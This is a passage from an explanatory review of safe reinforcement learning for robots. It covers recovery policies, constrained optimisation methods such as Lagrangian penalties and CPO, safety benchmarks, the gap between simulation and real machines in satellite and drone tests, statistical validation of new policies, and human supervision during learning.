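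The doctoral thesis *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) describes a robot that learns the probability that its behaviour will become unsafe. While the estimate is low, the robot works on its task. When it gets too high, a separate *recovery policy* takes over and steers the robot back towards safety.

A fixed limit on risk can be hard to apply in a state that is already dangerous, because every action may exceed it. In 2021, Nolan Wagener, Byron Boots and Ching-An Cheng proposed *advantage-based intervention*, which compares the learner's action with a backup policy's. If the backup has a 2 percent chance of failing from the current state, a rule that tolerates an increase of one percentage point allows an action that raises the chance to 2.5 percent, but an action that raises it to 6 percent triggers the backup. The learner also receives a penalty for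 each intervention, so that it learns to avoid them. Small permitted increases can still add up over a long run.

Google researchers led by Tsung-Yen Yang tested a learner with a recovery policy on a real four-legged robot in 2022. The recovery policy took over when the learner was about to break a safety limit, and returned control when it predicted no further violation. The robot practised skills such as walking efficiently and balancing on two legs, and fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes. In simulation, robots using the method fell 48.6 percent less often on average than those using the methods it was compared with.

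Four falls in 115 minutes would be about one every half hour. That may be acceptable for a robot that someone can stand up again, but a drone that crashed that often would be useless.

### Why learning from failures requires failures

A risk estimator trained only on safe flights can fit its data perfectly by predicting zero risk everywhere. From a thousand independent flights without a crash, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the average crash rate is below about 0.3 percent, but not which actions would cause a crash. If one flight in a thousand ends in a crash, collecting ten examples takes about 10,000 flights. A good recovery policy makes crashes even rarer, so the estimator gets little new data about the states that are most important to recognise.

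García and Fernández point out that random exploration has to visit a bad state before it can label it as bad. An engineer can instead use prior knowledge to label states in advance, for example by setting a limit on rotation speed. Thananjeyan describes a group of algorithms that rely on successes. The robot remembers states from which it has completed its task, and explores further only while it can probably return to one of them. This requires no failures, but it rules out safe states that the robot has no evidence about.

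Otherwise, the examples of failure have to come from sources that add little harm, such as old accident records, supervised trials or a simulator. But a risk estimate trained on simulated crashes inherits the simulator's errors.

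## What do constrained learning algorithms guarantee, and what do their benchmarks test?

Safe sets and filters require detailed knowledge of the machine, which is hard to obtain for a robot with dozens of joints. Researchers who train large neural networks therefore often settle for a weaker kind of limit. They cap a policy's average *cost*, the separate score for harm that SOOPER and ActSafe also limit. This gives a *constrained Markov decision process*:

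maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

For the hovering drone, the cost could be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. A limit of d = 0.01 then allows an average of one crash per hundred flights.

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but can't tell in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot violated the safety constraint by a huge margin, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

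### A price on cost

A *Lagrangian method* adjusts the penalty during training. It puts a price, λ (lambda), on cost above the limit:

score = expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose an opponent chooses λ to make this score as low as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can push the score down indefinitely by raising λ. If the policy is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves only the reward. The policy that scores best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward among those within the limit. The algorithm approximates the contest in small steps. It changes the policy to raise the score, then updates the price:

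new λ = λ + (step size) × (measured cost − d), or 0 if the result is negative

Suppose a drone can fly in two ways. An aggressive policy averages a return of 230 and crashes on 5 percent of flights, while a cautious one averages 210 and crashes on 0.5 percent. The cautious policy scores higher once λ, the penalty per crash, exceeds 20/0.045, or about 444. If the crash limit is 1 percent, λ starts at zero and the step size is 1,000, each update under the aggressive policy adds 1,000 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 40 to λ, so the learner switches to the cautious policy after 12 updates. At 100 flights per update, the drone has crashed about 60 times by then. Under the cautious policy λ falls by 5 per update, and after eight updates the aggressive policy scores higher again for one update. From then on the drone crashes on 1 percent of flights on average, which meets the limit, but in every ninth batch it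 crashes on 5 percent.

Real policies change more gradually, but the same lag makes their cost swing around the limit. Achiam and colleagues point out that the method guarantees the limit only for the policy it converges to. In simple tasks they could prevent the early violations by starting with a very high λ, but this sometimes reduced reward a lot. Because λ adds up past violations, it behaves like the integral term of a PID controller, and a later variant adds proportional and derivative terms to damp the swings.

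### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay near the limit. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), works out the price afresh at each update:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Estimate how the return and the cost would respond to small changes in the network's weights.
3. Choose the change with the highest predicted return, provided that the predicted cost is within the limit and the action probabilities stay close to the old ones.
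4. Check the new policy against estimates from the recorded runs, and shrink the step if it fails.
5. If no nearby policy appears to meet the limit, ignore the reward and simply reduce the cost.

The predictions assume that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one. A theorem bounds the resulting error:

expected cost of new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits how far the action probabilities may move, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected later cost in any state. With common settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 1,400 × ε. If an unsafe step costs 1, no policy can incur a discounted cost above 100. Once ε exceeds about 0.07, the second term alone is larger than that, so the bound excludes no policy.

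The theorem also assumes an exact solution to step 3. The practical algorithm treats cost as a linear function of the weights and estimates everything from a limited number of runs, so it can make an update that breaks the limit. Step 5 is meant to recover from such updates. Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin by penalizing the learner for the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

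In their own simulated tests, CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often overshot before settling. Two years later, Achiam, working with Ray and Amodei, found the opposite on 18 harder tasks in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. After training, CPO's excess over the cost limit was 59 percent of ordinary PPO's, compared with 3 percent for PPO with a Lagrangian penalty. However, CPO kept 78 percent of ordinary PPO's return, and the Lagrangian method kept only 24 percent.

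*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) modifies CPO by improving the reward first and then moving the policy back to the nearest one that meets the limit. In later tests, this made a simulated drone much safer with some loss of reward, but on a six-jointed arm it lowered the reward without making the arm safer.

### What an average limit permits

A drone that crashes on one flight in a hundred satisfies a limit of 0.01 crashes per flight, however many flights it makes. Most benchmarks count unsafe steps instead of crashes and allow an average of 25 per episode. A robot could meet that limit with no unsafe steps in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth.

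Ray and colleagues mention three stricter kinds of constraint, two of which can distinguish between policies with the same average cost. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 10 in every episode has the same average as one that incurs nothing in 99 episodes and 1,000 in the hundredth. A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a large total cost. It could allow a cost above 100 in at most 0.5 percent of episodes, and the second policy would fail because it exceeds 100 in 1 percent of them. A constraint on *conditional value at risk* limits the average cost over the worst outcomes. Over the worst 1 percent of episodes, that average is 10 for the first policy and 1,000 for the second.

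The third kind limits the expected cost in every state, so safe steps can't make up for a dangerous one. It still permits small risks at each step, and these add up. A drone with a 0.1 percent chance of crashing at each of 480 steps has a 38 percent chance of crashing during the flight.

Setting the limit to zero closes these gaps. If cost can never be negative, an average cost of zero means the probability of any violation is zero. Filters use a model of the machine to try to prevent all violations, but learning to do this from a cost signal is difficult. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero on dense obstacle courses and scores each method by its probability of staying safe. A method can qualify for the best score with a positive reward and only a 50 percent probability of staying safe.

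None of these constraints sets a minimum return. As with a filter, the best permitted policy is at least as good as an existing controller that meets the limit, but a learner may never find that policy and may get a far lower return while learning. An engineer could add a second constraint that expected return be at least the baseline's, but an algorithm that enforces its limits only at convergence would not protect performance during learning.

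### The benchmarks

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to compare these algorithms. Three simulated robots (a point that turns and moves, a small car and a four-legged robot) must reach a goal, press a button or push a box. They should avoid fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects, wrong buttons and "hazards", which are forbidden circles on the floor. A step with any unsafe contact normally has a cost of 1. The layout changes every episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route. Algorithms are scored on final return, final cost and average cost per step throughout training. Any policy over the cost limit ranks below every policy within it.

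OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrated the aim with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. The Lagrangian methods do not meet that aim, because a penalty weight that starts at zero rises only after the learner has exceeded the limit. In the 18-task comparison, the Lagrangian version of PPO still incurred a quarter of ordinary PPO's cost per step over training.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added more robots, camera input, speed limits and tasks for several robots. On six speed-limit tasks, the Lagrangian version of PPO cut cost by 98 percent and reward by 45 percent. Navigation was harder. In a task where a car had to press buttons, only two of eight constrained algorithms met the cost limit of 25, and neither earned more than 1 percent of ordinary PPO's reward, about as much as a car that stayed still.

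*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) includes robot arms, a drone and "ghosts", dangerous zones that slowly follow the robot. The cost limit was set to zero, and CPO, its projection variant and the Lagrangian methods all struggled to reach it. In four representative tests, the Lagrangian methods were the safest but earned less reward than CPO and its variant. The drone is easier to fly than a real one because it hovers when the learner does nothing.

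The latest broad comparison is by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*. They ran eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, gave each learner 500 million steps and repeated every experiment ten times. A method counted as safe on a task if its final policy had an average cost below 25. The safe method with the highest reward won the task.

| Method | How it treats cost | Safe on | Tasks won (of 24) |
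|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with fixed penalty | Subtracts it from reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a price | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts a price with a PID rule | 79% | 1 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |
| FOCOPS | Limits each update, as CPO does | 83% | 6 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |

The Lagrangian method was again the safest and again earned little reward. P3O won the most tasks but broke the limit on more than a quarter of them. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the Lagrangian method's reward by much more than raising it to 35 increased it. Learning from camera images was harder, and even ordinary PPO learned nothing useful from them on five of the eight tasks.

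The final scores also don't show whether a method broke the cost limit earlier in training. Tomilin and colleagues compared four of the constrained methods on a task in which a humanoid had to walk below a speed limit. All four ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training, and P3O's excess averaged more than 25 over the full training run. The PID rule reduced violations compared with the plain Lagrangian method on every task where either method had violations.

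### What the tests leave out

The benchmarks usually compare learners with ordinary PPO, so a high score does not show that a learner could replace an existing controller. Ray and colleagues rejected "return above a minimum value" as a definition of safety because it mixes up how well a robot does its job with how much harm it does. That is a good reason to measure the two separately, but it leaves untested the requirement that a learner never do worse than a human or a classical controller. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) partly fills this gap by running traditional controllers and learners on the same tasks, with constraints and repeatable disturbances to the commands, sensor readings and mass. However, it tests them only on simple machines, namely a cart balancing a pole and quadcopters that move in one or two dimensions.

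Resetting a simulated robot normally has no consequences. In Safety Gym, a robot can drive through a hazard and carry on, and only its score changes. A few tests are stricter. In one *CRAX* task, a fall ends the episode and adds to the cost, but the simulator immediately supplies a new robot. At the hovering drone's rate of 48 decisions a second, the 500 million steps in that comparison would take four months of continuous flight.

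The benchmarks also give the learner a cost signal for every hazard they count, whereas engineers may overlook some of the dangers to a real machine. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that designers can get the cost wrong, but reply that a program could learn costs from human data and that a rule such as not striking people would carry over from one job to another. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) tests a version of learning from human data on Safety-Gymnasium, where the learner infers the constraints from demonstrations. On the car's button task, its algorithm cut the cost by 76 percent to about 70, still nearly three times the usual limit.

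These tests also measure rare accidents poorly, because their hazards are common enough for the learner to meet them often and the evaluations are short. Tomilin and colleagues evaluated each final policy on 128 episodes. A policy that crashed in one of every hundred episodes on average would have a 28 percent chance of completing all 128 without a crash.

Safety Gym's third score was meant to capture damage during training, which comparisons of final policies leave out. Ray and colleagues argue that the score should include all the learner's experience, because equal costs usually mean equal risk whenever they occur. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, two methods that correct unsafe actions ran without any constraint for the first third of training, to gather data about danger. Oh and colleagues did count violations during learning when they tested their filter on Safety-Gymnasium.

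These simplifications exist mainly because comparing algorithms takes an enormous amount of simulated experience. Tomilin and colleagues found that with only three repetitions, the uncertainty in a score averaged about 40 percent of the score. Their full evaluation needed trillions of steps, which took two weeks on one graphics processor and would have taken nearly a year in Safety-Gymnasium. Ray and colleagues described their environments as inspired by problems in robotics, not exact simulations of them, and Ji and colleagues warn that results may not transfer to complex real applications. Researchers still rely on the same tests. *SGPC* (2026), from November, uses eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the default limit of 25, plus tighter limits of 15 and 5.

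### Staying within the limit throughout learning

In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) aimed to keep every intermediate policy safe so that an engineer could stop training at any time. They demonstrated the method on a simulated navigation task. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) introduced the update rule behind the current version. In November 2026, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues extended it to work with PPO in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on a humanoid and a drone.

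The rule, called *robust safe gradient flow*, looks for the change in the network's weights, ξ, that is closest to the one the task reward favours, subject to:

α × C + (rate of change of C in the direction ξ) + (β/2) × ‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

C is the expected cost minus the limit, so C is zero or less for a safe policy. The condition is the barrier condition used in safety filters, applied to the policy's weights instead of the machine's state. The last term restricts large steps, whose effects are harder to predict. In practice, the program calculates an ordinary PPO update, keeps it if it meets the condition, and otherwise replaces it with the closest update that does.

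Mestres and colleagues proved that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability no policy over a chosen number of updates exceeds the limit by more than a certain margin. If the first policy is unsafe, the updates shrink its excess over the limit towards that margin. Simulating more episodes per update reduces the part of the margin due to sampling error, but not the part due to bias in the estimates. An engineer who knew the margin could tighten the limit by that amount.

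But the margin can be very large. One of its terms is at least (sampling error)² / (2αβ). The humanoid experiments used α = 0.00002 and β = 1, so an error of 0.1 would add at least 250 to the margin, even though the discounted cost could never reach 100. Mestres and colleagues say that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, and that the experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions on the number of episodes and the step size.

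The theory also covers a direct limit on the probability of any violation during an episode, but learning tended to stall when the team used one. Instead, they used a cost designed to imply such a limit, with a target of 10 percent for the humanoid and 5 percent for the drone. The cost implies exactly that limit only without discounting. With their discount factor of 0.99, a violation in the last of the humanoid's 500 steps counts less than 1 percent as much as one in the first. Their formula then turns the 10 percent target into a bound of about 300 percent, which doesn't limit the probability of a violation at all.

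All the training took place in simulators. The humanoid, a Unitree G1, learned to walk, squat and crawl within limits such as a minimum or maximum body height, and the Crazyflie learned to reach changing targets among moving obstacles. On both robots, the new method produced far fewer violations than ordinary PPO. On the squatting task, it was safer than both CPO and the Lagrangian method, and it earned more reward than CPO and about the same as the Lagrangian method. PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well, but the right penalty varied from task to task.

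The team then ran the trained policies on the real robots without further learning, so these tests don't show whether the method would keep a real robot safe while it learns. The humanoid squatted and crawled, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. The team did not report how many trials they ran or how many failed. Conventional controllers on both robots carried out the policies' commands, but the team did not compare the policies with an existing controller for the whole task.

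## Why can a policy that is safe in simulation fail on the real machine?

A learner can crash in simulation without damaging anything, and engineers can freeze the finished policy before it controls a real machine. Whether the policy is safe on the real machine depends on how well the simulator matches that machine. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on the real machine.

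### Where the gap comes from

Delays are a common cause of failure. A simple simulator carries out each command at once, while a real machine needs time to read its sensors, compute an action and change the speed of a motor. For the car approaching a wall, a delay of 0.1 seconds that the simulator left out was enough to cause a collision. Motors and brakes can also stick or respond unevenly.

Sensors also add errors. *A General Infrastructure and Workflow for Quadrotor Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists inaccurate estimates of the drone's position and motion among the reasons few learned quadcopter policies have flown outdoors. Indoors, external cameras can track the drone. The paper also mentions small differences between the simulated robot and the real one. Wear and collisions make such differences larger, as Lambert and colleagues found with their Crazyflie.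 Weather can bring gusts and temperatures that the simulation didn't include.

Other people are probably the hardest part to simulate. A simulated pedestrian follows rules that a programmer wrote or a model learned from recordings, and recordings made with the old driver can't show how people will react to the new policy. For example, a real pedestrian may step into the road because the car slowed down, or behave differently around a car that drives in an unfamiliar way.

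### Why small errors in a simulator matter

Training favours whatever raises the simulated score, so it tends to steer the policy towards situations where the simulator overestimates performance, which a random policy would reach only by chance. If the simulator omits the brake delay, driving at 5 m/s looks safe and scores higher than driving at 4.5 m/s, so the car learns to drive at 5 m/s. If the simulator instead made the brakes too weak, the car would only drive more slowly than necessary.

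The same bias appears when engineers use a simulator to pick the best of many policies. Suppose 100 policies are equally good, but each simulated score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The policy with the highest score will look about 25 points better than it is.

Safety limits are especially sensitive to errors in the simulation, because a learner that gains reward by taking risks ends up right at the limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a small example. Suppose an action may lead to a hazard at most 55 percent of the time. In simulation, a risky action does so 55 percent of the time and a more cautious one 50 percent, but in reality both figures are five percentage points higher. The risky action earns more reward and just meets the limit in simulation, so the learner chooses it. In reality it breaks the limit at 60 percent, while the cautious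 action would have met it. The same thing happens however small the error is.

The average return may hardly change when this happens. In the hovering example, a perfect flight scores 240 and an immediate crash scores −100. Suppose a policy crashes on one flight in a thousand in simulation and one in a hundred in reality. Its average return falls by only 1.3 percent, even though crashes are ten times as common.

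### A learned controller in orbit

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test in which a learned controller turned a satellite in orbit. The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kilograms and went into orbit in January 2025. It turns using three reaction wheels. When a motor spins a wheel faster in one direction, the satellite rotates in the other. Once a second, the controller reads 39 numbers describing the satellite's current and previous states and the last command, then sets the torque on each wheel.

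The controller learned entirely in simulation. It earned the most reward when the satellite was within about one degree of its target and turning slowly, and it lost reward when the satellite turned away from it. The last stage of training took a billion steps, or about 32 years of real time. The team varied the simulated satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 percent per axis, along with its orbit and initial rotation. They measured sensor noise on a test model in a vacuum chamber and made it 20 percent larger in the simulator.

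In orbit, the reaction wheels had faults that the simulator did not include. After switching on, a wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds, and the delay differed from wheel to wheel. Wheels also became unresponsive near zero speed. During one manoeuvre, a wheel twice failed to respond for several seconds, and the satellite took 132 seconds to settle. The team chose not to add these faults to the simulator and retrain the policy, because they wanted to see whether it could handle faults it had not been trained on.

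In the main test, the satellite made seven turns within 15 minutes. It counted as settled once its error had stayed below one degree on all three axes for at least 15 seconds. The team simulated the same turns, and also ran the test with the satellite's default controller, a proportional-derivative controller (PID without the integral term). These are the times each took to settle:

| Turn | Learned, simulated | Learned, in orbit | Default, in orbit |
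|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 s | 44 s | did not settle |
| 2 | 38 s | 92 s | did not settle |
| 3 | 38 s | 66 s | 66 s |
| 4 | 36 s | 44 s | did not settle |
| 5 | 38 s | 96 s | 72 s |
| 6 | 38 s | 74 s | 74 s |
| 7 | 36 s | 44 s | did not settle |

The first turn began from whatever direction the satellite was facing, so it differed between the two controllers. The other six were the same turn repeated. On average, the learned controller took about twice as long in orbit as in simulation, but it reached the required accuracy every time. In a second test with six different turns, the learned controller settled in all six, while the default controller settled in two.

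These results do not show that learning beats classical control. The strictest pointing accuracy the satellite's original mission needed was 17 degrees, so its engineers had not tuned the default controller for high performance. Djebko and colleagues present that controller's results as a reference, not a direct comparison. With the tolerance relaxed to 1.8 degrees, the default controller settled in all seven turns. It also moved the satellite more smoothly than the learned controller, and settled at least as fast in the three turns where it met the stricter standard. Both controllers relied only on gyroscopes, which can drift, and the figures for how close the satellite came to its target are based on those sensors' readings.

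A separate monitor, called the Safety Cage, ran alongside the learned controller. It could switch the controller off if a wheel spun too fast or the satellite rotated at more than 20 degrees a second, but this was never necessary. Limits on wheel speed and torque also restricted how fast the satellite could spin if the controller malfunctioned. After a shutdown, the satellite would tumble until an operator intervened. Tumbling is safe for InnoCube because it has solar panels on every long side and still gains power.

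The satellite also tolerates unresponsive actuators. It keeps drifting while its wheels don't respond to commands, and the controller can correct the error once they do. A drone would crash if its motors didn't respond for 20 seconds.

### Training on many simulators at once

LeLaR's training is an example of *domain randomisation*. Each simulated run uses slightly different physical properties, picked at random from ranges the engineers choose. A policy that works only for one exact mass scores badly on the other variants, so training favours policies that tolerate variation. If the real machine lies within the ranges, it should behave like one more variant.

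The method can't prepare a policy for an effect missing from every variant, unless learning to tolerate other changes happens to help. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car in a simple simulator and tested it in a more realistic one that included tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour. The car broke its safety limit, and did so again after they widened the range of throttle strengths in training from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

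Averaging cost over the simulated variants can also hide one in which the policy is unsafe. Suppose the limit is a cost of 25 per episode. A policy that incurs 20 in nine variants and 60 in the tenth averages 24, so it passes. But if the real machine resembles the tenth variant, the policy will incur about 60 per episode, more than twice the limit.

### Which training choices help a quadcopter

Engineers can also make the simulator more accurate. *Using Simulation Optimization to Improve Zero-shot Policy Transfer of Quadrotors* (2022) adjusts the simulator using data. Policies trained in the adjusted simulator controlled a real quadcopter's motors directly without further training, using only onboard sensors and computing.

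The choice of inputs also affects how well a policy transfers to the real machine. In *The Power of Input* (2024), Dionigi, Costante and Loianno trained policies in simulation with eight combinations of inputs and flew them on a real quadcopter without further training. All eight received the drone's position relative to its target and their own previous commands. Some also received the drone's orientation, its rotation rate or both. Each policy received the ten most recent readings, and the simulator varied mass, drag and other properties by up to 10 percent and added delays of up to 10 milliseconds.

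Two of the policies never learned to fly, because they received the target's direction relative to the room but not the drone's orientation. Among the others, those with the most information did worst. The table gives position errors in centimetres, averaged over three flights. The last column is the average over three paths flown at double speed:

| Controller | Hovering | Fast paths |
|---|---|---|
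| Target position, orientation and rotation rate | 4.6 | 10.4 |
| Target position and orientation | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Target position relative to the drone only | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| PID | 1.5 | 8.0 |

Dionigi and colleagues suggest that extra inputs made learning harder. The third policy is useful in practice because a camera on the drone can supply its input. As in the Crazyflie test described earlier, PID hovered most accurately, but the best learned policies followed fast paths more closely. The team tuned the PID controller by hand and included it only for reference, noting that more complex classical controllers can follow paths to within a centimetre.

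Adding velocity as an input made the best policy less accurate. *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy* (2024) recommends the opposite, giving the policy both velocity and orientation. The two results may be compatible, since a policy that sees ten past positions can work out its velocity from them. The paper's other recommendations are:

- penalize abrupt changes between successive actions
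- measure the drone's real properties and randomise only selected ones
- train on large batches of data
- tell the network that estimates future rewards during training how much time has passed

Together, these choices cut a Crazyflie's tracking error by more than half compared with leading learned controllers.

For outdoor flight, Huang and colleagues describe the drone's surroundings relative to the drone itself, so the policy does not need the drone's position on a map. Using only onboard sensors, one of their drones tried to dodge a football flying at about 15 m/s.

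These studies mostly measure accuracy. A drone that stays close to its path on average may still exceed a safety limit now and then.

### Penalizing disagreement between simulators

SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues propose, adds a safety margin where the simulators disagree. At each training step, the program gives the same state and action to several simulators with different physical properties and compares their predictions of the next state. The learner then has to keep this total within the limit:

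penalized cost = cost + λ × (variance of the predicted next states)

When a pole is balanced upright on a cart, a small change in the motor's strength can decide which way the pole falls. The predictions therefore differ a lot, and the learner has to penalize such states even if nothing has gone wrong there in simulation.

A proven upper bound justifies SPiDR's penalty. A policy's real cost is at most its average simulated cost plus a term that grows with the distance between the simulated and real dynamics. A penalty at least as large as that term therefore keeps the real expected cost within the limit. Calculating the distance requires data from the real machine, so SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute. The proof requires the real machine to be fairly close to the simulated ones. If every simulator omits the same delay, they may all make the same wrong prediction,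 and the penalty will be too small.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The robot had to follow commands to walk and turn while keeping its joints out of the outer quarter of their range, where its legs can collide. On both machines, ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the safety limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it in simulation and in reality.

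On the walking robot, the two methods lost a similar amount of return when moved to hardware, so looking only at return would have missed that one of them was breaking the safety limit. On the race car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the other policy drove faster and often overshot its target.

A simpler remedy is to train in simulation with a stricter limit than the real one. For the race car, even a limit of zero in simulation did not keep the real car within its limit, partly because the learner could not meet the stricter limit.

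The main difficulty with SPiDR is choosing λ. The recommended procedure starts with a large value, tests the policy on the real machine, and lowers λ until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first trial is safe if the starting value is large enough, which engineers have to judge. Later trials use real data to recover performance, so the final policy does not come from simulation alone.

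### Testing a new policy on the old one's records

Domain randomisation and SPiDR change how a policy learns, but do not check the finished policy against the real machine before it takes control. In November 2026, Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, introduced such a check, called Dejavu. It uses recordings of a safe policy that already runs the machine:

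1. Train a candidate policy in simulation, starting from the current one and penalizing large departures from it. Then freeze the candidate.
2. Record the current policy on the real machine. Use importance weighting to estimate the costs that the candidate would have incurred, with a cap on the weights.
3. After each batch of recordings, calculate an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost. If the bound is within the limit, the candidate replaces the current policy.
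4. If the candidate has not passed when the data budget runs out, or looks unlikely to pass, keep the current policy and reuse the recordings to test the next candidate.

Checking after every batch would normally be a mistake, because it gives a bad policy many chances to pass by luck. Dejavu avoids this with a calculation that resembles gambling. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each recorded run that the candidate's cost will be below the limit:

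new capital = old capital × (1 + stake × (limit − reweighted cost))

The costs and the limit are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the candidate's expected cost is at or above the limit, the gambler cannot expect to make money on any bet, so the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The engineer can therefore stop the test and judge the candidate safe as soon as the capital reaches 20, and an unsafe candidate will pass at most 5 percent of the time.

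Engineers may also test many candidates over a machine's lifetime, and each test adds to the chance of error. Dejavu sets a fixed total for that chance and divides it among the tests. The shares start at 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of the total and never add up to more than the whole. When a candidate passes, its test's share goes to the next test. In the experiments, the total was 7.5 percent, and another 2.5 percent covered the possibility that the first policy was already unsafe. The probability that any policy in use would ever have an expected cost above the limit was therefore at most 10 percent.

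This guarantee holds no matter how inaccurate the simulator is. A poor simulator produces candidates that are closer to the limit, which need more real data to pass, or beyond it, which never pass. When the reweighted costs vary a lot, halving the distance to the limit can quadruple the number of recordings needed.

Even a perfect candidate needs a lot of data to pass the tests. One task was to control a simulated running robot with a speed limit. The formulas imply that a candidate that never broke this limit would need about 425 recorded runs of 1,000 steps to pass the first test. The hovering drone, which makes 48 decisions a second, would have to fly for about two and a half hours to record that many steps. Dejavu used about 9.6 million steps on average over its whole sequence of tests on this task, which would take the drone more than two days.

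Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, with 20 repetitions each. A second simulator with different physical properties stood in for the real machine. On all three tasks, Dejavu produced an unsafe policy in no more than the allowed share of repetitions. High-confidence policy improvement, the earlier test based on importance weighting, was also safe but hardly improved on the starting policy. SPiDR was safe and needed no recordings for training, but it earned less reward than Dejavu and its penalty needed tuning for each task. Constrained policy optimisation, which learned directly on the second simulator, earned the most reward but often broke the safety limit.

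The proof assumes that the cap on the weights never takes effect, because the cap can make a candidate look safer than it is. That assumption did not fully hold in these tests. The weights kept on average only 80 percent of their proper total on the running task, and 92 and 98 percent on the other two. As with other uses of importance weighting, recordings of an ordinary PID controller would not be enough for this test. The test checks only cost, so a candidate that passes could still earn a lower return than the policy it replaces.

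The proof also assumes that the recorded runs are independent and that the machine's behaviour does not change over time. If a drone's propellers wear down or the wind picks up after the test, the guarantee may no longer hold.

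## Can a human supervisor keep a learner at human level?

Tests on recorded runs cannot predict a worn propeller or a change in the wind, but a person watching the machine may notice the problem and take over. A human operator can also set the standard that a learner has to match, teach it by demonstration, and supervise it while it practises. One person often does all three, so a fault in one role affects the others. For example, a driver who brakes late sets a low standard, gives the learner bad examples, and steps in late when it goes wrong.

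### Learning with a safety driver

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues describe their work as the first demonstration of deep reinforcement learning on a real car. A two-seat electric Renault Twizy had to follow its lane along 250 metres of private road. The policy received the image from one camera, the speed and the steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward was forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took control, so the car earned more by going further without an intervention.

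The driver took over when the car had left its lane and could not recover, then returned it to the middle of the road. Meanwhile the program spent about 25 seconds updating the policy. The driver could also cancel an episode that had ended for another reason, such as another vehicle needing the road. The team chose the exploration noise partly for the driver's comfort, since people can anticipate small, brief deviations more easily than large ones.

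The table shows the best result for each method:

| Policy | Training episodes | Training time | Interventions in test | Metres per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | 34 | 7 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | 11 | 23 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 37 min | 1 | 143 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 15 min | 0 | no interventions |

Learning was quick partly because the team had already tuned the algorithm's settings in a simulator. The road was also short and the car never exceeded 10 km/h for long, because going faster ended the episode.

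The best learner covered only 195.5 metres over its 11 training episodes, or about 18 metres per episode. The safety driver could have driven the whole road every time. A safety driver can thus enforce a safety constraint during learning while the car still drives far worse than a human.

Interventions also become rarer as the policy improves, so they provide less information. Kendall and colleagues expect that a learner will need a better reward to surpass human drivers. They note that a car trained with a reward based on interventions might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain.

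### Training a model to copy a supervisor's vetoes

Fifteen minutes of supervision is cheap, but most learners need far more practice than that. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to hand the supervision over to a neural network. They tested the idea on three Atari games:

1. A person watches every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. When the learner proposes a catastrophic action, the person blocks it and substitutes a safe one, and the learner loses reward.
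2. The program trains a second network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. The researchers set it to block anything doubtful, because a missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm.
3. The Blocker replaces the person, and the learner trains at full speed.

The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and as shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. In both games, the supervised learner played well and never caused a catastrophe, while learners without supervision caused more than 10,000.

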